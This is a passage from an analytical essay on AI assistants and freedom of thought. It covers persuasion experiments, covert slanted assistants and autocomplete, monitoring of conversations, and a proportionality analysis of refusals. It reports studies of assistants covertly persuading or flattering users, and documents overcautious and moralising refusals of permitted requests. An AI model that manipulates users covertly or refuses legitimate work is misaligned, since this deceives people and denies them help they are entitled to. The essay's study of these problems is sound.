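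In these experiments, giving the models information about the person added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that an assistant will tailor its arguments to each user's weaknesses. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When told to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, far more than most people could verify while talking.

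Assistants can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and e-mail address on a separate website. In the first experiment, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely.

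The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The models were therefore mostly getting people to act on opinions they already held, which threatens freedom of thought less than planting new ones would. However, some of the strategies appealed to people's emotions or to the regret they might feel later, which may not give anyone a better reason to sign.

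All of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation they might never have had otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an assistant tries to influence people during ordinary use. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, recruited American voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They told it to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

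Those eight weeks moved people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the unmodified assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their views by 0.49 points. The researchers also treated answers to a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as votes in a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, while the eight-week covert campaign changed it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

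The covert campaign was weak partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw the subject mentioned. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. Some users also seem to have noticed that something was wrong, since the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it.

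Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. But the instructions they used were deliberately restrained and concerned a single issue. A company that trained its model to favour one side, or had it draw on slanted sources, might achieve more.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

A writing assistant has many opportunities to influence people, because it makes suggestions about the subject they are thinking through. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions they expressed in the post and those they reported in a survey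 afterwards.

A later study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested about 2,500 people with slanted autocomplete on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants moved roughly half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions could influence people who ignored them. Most participants did not notice the bias or the change in their own views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had warned people about the bias before or after the task and that "nothing helped".

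According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the ones it suggests. They still exercise judgment, but over ideas that somebody else has selected. That would explain how a person can reject every suggestion and still come away with a different view.

Half a point is about ten times the shift that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert persuasion, although the issues were different. So influence isn't weak just because it is covert. The autocomplete was slanted on the subject people were already writing about, whereas the assistant in the eight-week experiment had to wait for a chance to raise its issue. A student who drafts an essay on the death penalty with a slanted assistant is probably at greater risk of being swayed than someone whose assistant occasionally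 mentions politics while helping with a household budget.

### Persuasion, flattery and hidden slant

A large effect does not make persuasion unlawful. ODIHR accepts that freedom of thought does not shield anyone from other people's thoughts or everyday persuasion. Persuading people is part of freedom of expression, and someone who hears an argument can usually check it, answer it or walk away. A law that banned arguments because they were very effective would ban many of the best ones. Cheong adopts law professor Helen Norton's distinction between persuasion, which openly appeals to someone's judgment, and manipulation, which influences them in ways they may not notice.

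Shaheed's criteria for doubtful cases (consent, concealment, unequal power and harm) help separate the two. In request A, the student asks for the strongest case for a repugnant view, so they have consented to a one-sided argument and know they are reading one. But they haven't consented to false evidence. If the assistant invents facts to strengthen its case, it conceals something the student needs to judge the argument, and it can invent them faster than the student can check them.

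Flattery is harder to classify. The user can see the compliment but may not know that the model praises nearly everyone. Many people like a friendly assistant and would consent to some flattery, and praise for a mediocre poem does little harm. But telling someone who is losing touch with reality that their theory is brilliant is far more dangerous. Alegre and the policy researcher Aaron Shull have proposed additional factors, which ODIHR quotes, including how intense and prolonged the exposure is, whether it targets known psychological weaknesses, and whether people can say no in practice. By these standards, ordinary politeness is harmless, but a company that used people's insecurities to keep them talking might violate the right to freedom of thought.

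Hidden slant does worst on Shaheed's criteria because the user has not consented, the company conceals what it is doing, and only the company knows the assistant's instructions. Harm is harder to establish. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions, but only if they cause significant harm. A covert campaign that shifts the average voter very slightly may not significantly harm any individual voter, yet Velez and colleagues point out that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Alegre and Shull's test would suit such cases better because it also includes the scale of a practice.

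The legal case is simpler if a state orders the slant. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Radsch writes that DeepSeek aligns its answers with Communist Party policy as Chinese law requires. Because the state itself is trying to influence what people believe, a user there need not argue that it failed to control a private company. The user would still have to show that this influence goes beyond ordinary government propaganda, which states have seldom had to defend as an interference with thought.

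### Who else can read the conversation?

Even an assistant that gives balanced answers can expose what its users think. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that people may review ChatGPT conversations involving threats of serious harm to others, and that it may refer extreme cases to the police. Automated systems pick out these conversations first. Tech Issues Today reported that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, because such conversations are unusually private and a police visit can do harm. This matters to the person in request C, who may want to talk to an assistant about suicide because nobody else will hear.

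Governments can also ask for conversations. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand that is consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

OpenAI sometimes publishes what it finds in users' requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI later released details of this and other requests by the same user. Although few people will sympathise with someone who was trying to silence dissidents, the case shows that a refused request can leave a record, and that a company can study one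 person's requests closely enough to describe them in public.

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 led to the opposite complaint, that OpenAI had reported too little. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 for violent content but had not told the police because it saw no imminent threat. After the shooting, it said it would refer more cases to the police. A lower threshold might prevent an attack, but the police will also hear about more novelists and troubled teenagers.

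Courts can override a company's privacy promises in a lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. That duty ended in September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. A second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

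American courts have disagreed about whether the other side in a case can obtain legal work that someone has done with an assistant. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a man accused of fraud had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors use them, reasoning that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the man no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a judge in Michigan protected the work that a woman representing herself had done with ChatGPT on her lawsuit, because such programs are tools and not persons. The cases involved different rules and circumstances, but they also reflect two views of using an assistant, which can be seen as writing in a private notebook or as disclosing information to the company that provides it.

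### Revealing thoughts and punishing them

Monitoring users' conversations comes closer than refusing their requests to breaching the right not to reveal one's thoughts and the right not to be punished for them. A company that gives a conversation to the police reveals what someone was thinking, perhaps before that person had decided whether they meant it.

Even so, the absolute right probably does not cover most monitoring. It forbids forcing people to reveal their thoughts, and users type theirs voluntarily. A court order compels the company, not the user, to hand over the conversation. If courts treated the conversation like a diary, they could still order its disclosure for a good enough reason.

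Cheong proposes stronger protection under privacy law for what she calls "thinking out loud" with AI. American courts used to hold that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone records that showed where a man had been over a long period. Cheong argues that conversations in which people form their thoughts deserve at least similar protection. The comparison is persuasive, since months of conversations can reveal more about a person's mind than location records can.

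Disclosure can lead to punishment for thought, depending on how the authorities use what they learn. If someone has committed a crime, a court can use a conversation as evidence of intent without punishing the intent alone. But the court may mistake imagination for intent. When prosecutors charged a man in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, they cited a picture of people fleeing a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. Many people who never start fires ask for pictures of disasters. The risk is greater if no crime has happened yet, because the police may have only the person's words as evidence, much as the city did in *Doe v. City of Lafayette*.

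### Do people censor themselves?

Radsch argues that surveillance makes people anxious and leads them to censor themselves. The fall in sensitive searches after the Snowden revelations supports her argument. ODIHR also cites research by the legal scholar Jon Penney, who found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects such as terrorism after the revelations. Suspecting that somebody might be watching was enough to change these readers' behaviour, even without a fear of prosecution.

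That evidence comes from search engines and an encyclopedia after an unusually dramatic news story. People may behave differently with an assistant, which feels more private. Cheong reports that lawyers worry about this "false sense of privacy" because it leads people to share self-incriminating information that a court could later obtain. Some users may therefore be too open with an assistant and others too cautious, depending on what they have heard about monitoring. A direct test would compare what people ask an assistant when they know it keeps their conversations with what they ask when they know it does not.

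If people do censor themselves when monitored, monitoring may restrict their thinking more than refusals do. A person can take a refused question to another assistant, but fear of being recorded is a reason to avoid the subject with all of them.

### Rules both sides can accept

People who fear manipulation and people who resent refusals can both appeal to freedom of thought, and some rules would help one group but harm the other. A ban on political persuasion by assistants would protect users from slanted answers, but it would also keep the student in request A from getting the argument. A vague law against "manipulative" answers could have the same effect. ODIHR warns that automated moderation on social media often misclassifies satire and can silence the groups it is supposed to protect. A rule meant to defend free thought could easily deny the user in request B a satirical poem about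 a ruler.

Cheong holds both concerns. She bases the right to receive information on freedom of thought, because controlling information can keep a thought from forming, which is the most effective way to control it. She would also reconsider calling the right absolute. Courts would instead weigh how dominant the speaker is, what interests are at stake, whether people have alternatives, and how the outcome affects people's thinking. This would let a legislature place stricter duties on an assistant that serves most of the population than on a small rival.

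The most promising rule would let an assistant argue for any side a user asks it to, but bar its developer from secretly instructing it to promote a different aim. It would prohibit a company from doing what Velez and colleagues did in their experiment, but allow the student's request. It would not cover unintended slant, which would need testing and correction rather than a penalty for deceit.

Laws could also require companies to disclose when an advertiser has paid for an answer, just as the Oversight Board wants them to disclose government pressure. Cheong thinks American courts should allow laws that require factual information about AI systems, since stating a fact does not force a company to profess a belief. Disclosure is not enough by itself, because the warnings in the autocomplete experiments failed. Users also need a way to turn off unsolicited suggestions, and somebody has to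 check assistants for slant.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the same prompts over time and checking the answers for politicised changes. These audits can also reveal which subjects an assistant has stopped discussing, so critics of refusals should welcome them too. Auditors would still find it hard to detect a slant that appears only for certain users.

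Radsch's duty of loyalty could attract support from both sides if it meant serving the purposes users choose for themselves, within limits that protect other people. It would divide them again if a regulator decided what was good for users, because a company could then cite loyalty to justify refusing the student. Cheong's proposal for internal review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, carries a similar risk. A board that examined only the harm answers do would probably recommend more refusals, so it should also have to consider the harm done by refusing.

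Confidentiality is probably the easiest point of agreement. American law already limits what libraries may disclose about their readers, and Cheong cites this as a precedent for protecting intellectual exploration. A law could require companies to delete conversations when users ask, and require the police to get a warrant unless someone's life is in danger. The main disagreement would be about request D. An automatic filter can block instructions for a biological weapon without anyone reading the message, but if the company keeps no record, it can't notice that the same person keeps trying. The law could let companies keep flagged messages in that narrow category for a limited time. OpenAI already has rules for emergencies and legal demands, but it can change them, and unlike a statute, they don't bind its competitors.

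## How would a proportionality test judge particular restrictions?

A court would ask whether a state's restriction has a clear legal basis and a permitted aim, whether something milder would work, and whether the benefit outweighs what people lose. A company can ask the same questions about its own rules, but courts usually won't make it act on the answers. For each of the four requests, the verdict is therefore mostly a prediction about law if a state orders the restriction and mostly an ethical judgment if a company chooses it.

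### Request A: the case for a repugnant view

Suppose the student asks for the strongest case that nineteenth-century Americans made for slavery, and the assistant refuses. The aim of refusing would be to stop people from adopting the view and mistreating others because of it. A refusal is unlikely to achieve this, because the arguments are in any good library and a student who is half persuaded may conclude that nobody can answer them. The assistant could instead give the argument and then the best replies. Refusing also denies the student a chance to understand why intelligent people defended slavery and to practice refuting their arguments.

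A state that ordered this refusal would probably lose in court. It would have to show a direct and immediate connection between the student's reading and a threat to somebody, and an American court would presume that a ban on one viewpoint is unconstitutional. European law protects some views less. In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint of a politician whom Germany had convicted for denying the Holocaust in a speech to a regional parliament. A European state might therefore be able to ban assistants from arguing for Holocaust denial, although a private answer to a student is much less dangerous than a politician's speech.

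No law requires a company to answer the student, but ethically a general-purpose assistant should. The student isn't violating anyone's rights, and Kevin Mills is right that a developer's disapproval is not enough to justify a refusal. A company worried about embarrassing headlines could label the answer as an argument the user requested instead of refusing.

The verdict changes if the student asks for the same argument written as two hundred posts by invented people. Those posts would deceive readers about how many people hold the view, so a company should refuse to write them but still explain the argument. A state could also ban them, if its law targeted the deception and applied to every viewpoint.

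### Request B: a satirical poem about a ruler

If the user lived under the ruler and the government ordered assistants not to write such poems, it would probably say that it was protecting public order or the ruler's reputation. Both are permitted aims, but the Oversight Board notes that the UN Human Rights Committee considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with the Covenant. The ban would do little for public order, since people can write their own verses. It would mainly take away help with putting criticism into words, and perhaps the only safe place to try it out.

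The order therefore fails under international law, however precisely the government drafts it. Of the four requests, it also gives the user the strongest claim to freedom of thought itself, because the government wants to stop citizens from thinking critically about their rulers. Even if that claim is right, it may not help the user much, since the ruler's own courts will probably enforce the order.

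The company may have to choose between obeying and leaving the country. No human rights court can hear a complaint against it, but under the UN Guiding Principles it should look for ways to respect rights when local law conflicts with those rights. The company could challenge the order, limit the refusal to users in that country, and tell them that the law is why it refuses. The Board points out that social media companies already block some posts only in the country whose law forbids them. If the alternative is to withdraw an assistant that people also use for schoolwork and medical questions, a narrow refusal with an honest explanation is defensible. If the company is worried about the user's safety, it can warn them about the risk and let them decide.

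The company loses this defence if the user lives in Brisbane, where the ruler's law does not apply. Refusing there protects only the company's business. The Board ran its test from an Australian address, and most of the models refused requests for protest flyers even more often than requests for poems. An exile in Brisbane would need such a flyer to organise a lawful protest.

### Request C: talking about suicide

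A rule that ends any conversation about suicide and shows the number of a help line is meant to prevent suicide. Nobody disputes that aim, but it is doubtful that ending the conversation saves lives. The available research suggests that asking people about suicide does not make them more suicidal, and someone who sees the number may not call it. The assistant could instead continue the conversation, withhold methods and suggest the help line. Ending the conversation may also leave a person with nobody to talk to.

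A law that required assistants to mention a help line would easily pass the test. The outcome is harder to predict for a law that required them to end the conversation. States have a duty to protect life, and judges often defer to governments when the evidence about safety is uncertain. But the government would have to explain why a referral within the conversation isn't enough, and it would probably struggle to do so.

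Most of the company's legal risk comes from continuing the conversation. Families and state governments have sued over conversations that continued, so a cautious lawyer would recommend ending them. The ethical argument favours staying in the conversation without scolding. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) examined how 16 models word their refusals of harmful requests. About 40 percent of the refusals on suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. The study used requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, so a person who only wants to talk may get a kinder response.

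The test gives a different result if the person types the same message to a bank's help desk. The bank never offered to discuss its customers' feelings, so customers lose little if its assistant only gives them an emergency number. A state could reasonably require the assistant to do at least that much.

### Request D: instructions for a biological weapon

A precise ban on working instructions for a biological weapon would pass the test. Protecting life is a permitted aim, someone who is only curious loses little, and no milder measure protects the public once an attacker has the instructions. The state's case is weakest on effectiveness, because the uplift trials used 2025 models and gave mixed results. However, a court is unlikely to demand proof of a catastrophe before it lets a state guard against one. The state would lose if a court held that the absolute right covered the whole conversation,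 but no court has held that. It might also lose if it banned all answers about "dangerous biology", because that ban would cover much of a medical textbook.

The law also allows a company to refuse. The ethical argument goes further here than for the other requests, because it would be wrong for a company to answer.

Suppose the user asks how to grow a dangerous virus in cells, which vaccine laboratories also need to do. Refusing everyone would seriously hinder that work, and the company could instead check who is asking. A state that banned this help even for accredited laboratories would probably be acting disproportionately. A company that offered them no exemption from its filter would be within its rights, but the policy would be hard to defend ethically.

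### What the milder means cost

The easiest improvement is for assistants to say when they are refusing and why. Li and colleagues collected 3,200 responses and found that 23 percent of the refusals gave no reason. Another 70 percent called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, and only 6 percent cited the company's rules. A user who is told that their request is unethical still doesn't know whether a policy, a law or a mistake caused the refusal.

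When the company knows the cause, it should write the notice itself instead of leaving that to the model. Meta has done something similar since 2024 by telling users when it removes a post because of a government request. The main drawback is that a detailed explanation could help an attacker find gaps in a filter. For request D, the notice should therefore name only the prohibited category.

Answering the safe part of a request also works fairly well. Yuan and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to do this, with o3, which it had trained to refuse. The reviewers found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of the comparisons and o3 in 32 percent. They rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, but an experiment that changed only the safety training found a similar gain in helpfulness and about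 the same level of safety.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to imagine having a harmless or harmful motive and rate different kinds of response. Vague partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But nothing in the partial answers showed that information was missing, so people may have liked them partly because they didn't notice. Refusals that gave a reason were rated lower than partial answers but slightly higher than refusals that only pointed to another topic, particularly on transparency.

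An assistant can be open about what it leaves out and still help. When GPT-5 received the request about igniting fireworks from a distance, it said it wouldn't give the electrical details, recommended the manufacturer's data sheet and offered to draft questions for the supplier. Users may like this less than an answer that hides the omission, but they will know to look elsewhere for the missing details.

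Verified access gives some users more help than everyone else gets. OpenAI runs such a programme for cybersecurity, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must pass a government ID check, and since September 2026 members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Members who don't use one go back to the ordinary level of access. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI wants to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that users in the highest tiers can request a model that refuses less security work.

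The requirements for biology are stricter. OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is only for select institutions, so an independent scholar may be unable to get access.

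Verification also takes away people's anonymity. The company ends up with a list of who works on dangerous subjects, which a thief or a government might want. Requiring verification is reasonable for help with growing a virus, but it would be absurd for request B, because a satirist would have to show a passport before mocking a ruler who imprisons critics.

Most users can already appeal a refusal informally by rewording their request. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes a person who asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan. ChatGPT refused on safety grounds, then answered when the person rephrased the question. Rewording favours persistent and articulate people, including some attackers.

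An employee could correct the mistake on a formal appeal, but only by reading the conversation, and the answer might arrive days later, too late to help someone making request C at night. Appeals would be more useful for improving the rules. If a thousand students complained about the same refused history question, the company would have good reason to change its filter, even if they had all handed in their essays by then.

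Published rules and statistics would let outsiders check whether a company does what it promises. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests, and AI developers could do the same. They could also report how often their assistants refuse requests on each subject, which would take little effort. An overall figure would hide large differences between subjects. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models declined 95 percent of requests related to violent crime but only 47 percent of those for specialised advice. However, a company could improve its figures by replacing refusals with answers that leave out information without telling the user, so auditors would have to look for such omissions too.

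Letting adults choose their own settings makes sense when the main risk is to the user, as with explicit fiction or frank medical detail. It can't help with request D, which endangers other people. OpenAI has found looser settings harder to introduce than stricter ones. By September 2026, it had repeatedly postponed an adult-content option and had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced the launch of the stricter version for teenagers.

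Looser settings usually require proof of age, which again means users give up some privacy. Settings that only make the assistant stricter need no such proof, so companies could offer many more of them.

### Can the user choose another model?

El Touny became interested in refusals when Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise published reports on the use of AI in the Gaza war. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised them, so the refusal did little damage. But El Touny asks what would happen to someone whose country or employer allowed only Copilot.

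Downloadable models give users more independence, because the developer can't change or withdraw a copy that someone already has. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its Ergo model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. Mistral Large 4, from France, and Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are available in the same way. Amazon (2026) published scores for these models and for closed ones, which people can use only through a service. Higher scores are better.

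| Model | Weights | Professional work | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 89.0 | 35.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 86.7 | 3.1 |
| Ergo | Open | 86.2 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 90.8 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 84.4 | 70.2 |

The open models are about as good as the closed ones at professional work. They could probably write a decent essay for the student in request A or a poem for the user in request B, so it is hard to argue that one company's refusal prevents someone from pursuing a line of thought.

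Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people would use a hosted copy. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy the model will be to run at first. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon offers a hosted copy through its Bedrock service. However, a host can impose its own restrictions. Open models also refuse some requests, as Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models did in the Oversight Board's test.

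Someone who runs their own copy of a model can retrain it to refuse less. This helps both the satirist and the person making request D, whose messages no company will see. The science scores suggest that restrictions on the best closed models can still withhold abilities that those copies lack, although the tasks do not measure the ability to make weapons.

That advantage may be short-lived. On the same science tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo already score well above the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (6.3) and Claude Opus 4.8 (9.0). Refusals by the leading companies may therefore mainly delay misuse. Governments could use that time to make weapons harder to build in other ways, such as by checking who orders synthetic DNA. If an open model were equally capable, a company's biology filter might prevent too little harm to justify its wrongful refusals. A state might then want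 to stop developers from releasing such models, but that would take them away from everyone, so it would need much stronger evidence than a ban on one kind of answer.

### If every provider refused the same things

Alternatively, a few companies could supply nearly everyone and all apply the same limits. They could do so without any agreement, because many products run on the same underlying models and the companies fear the same lawsuits. The Council of Europe's guidance finds the market most concentrated among the companies that train those underlying models. It adds that users get locked in because they can't easily take their conversation history to a competitor.

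Shared refusals of requests A and B would then restrict users almost as much as a state ban, but no judge would have tested the restriction. Each company would owe its users a much better justification than it does now. Users would also have a somewhat stronger legal position, because a state may have to act when private refusals leave people no effective way to exercise a right. The state could require companies to let users move their data, or fund a public assistant, before it considered dictating what private assistants must say.

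A shared rule against talking about suicide would be even worse, since someone in crisis is unlikely to look for a model that will discuss it. But uniformity helps with request D, because a single permissive company could undo the caution of all the others. Companies therefore have good reason to agree on limits for help with weapons capable of mass killing, and to keep setting their own rules on political argument, satire and conversations about suicide.
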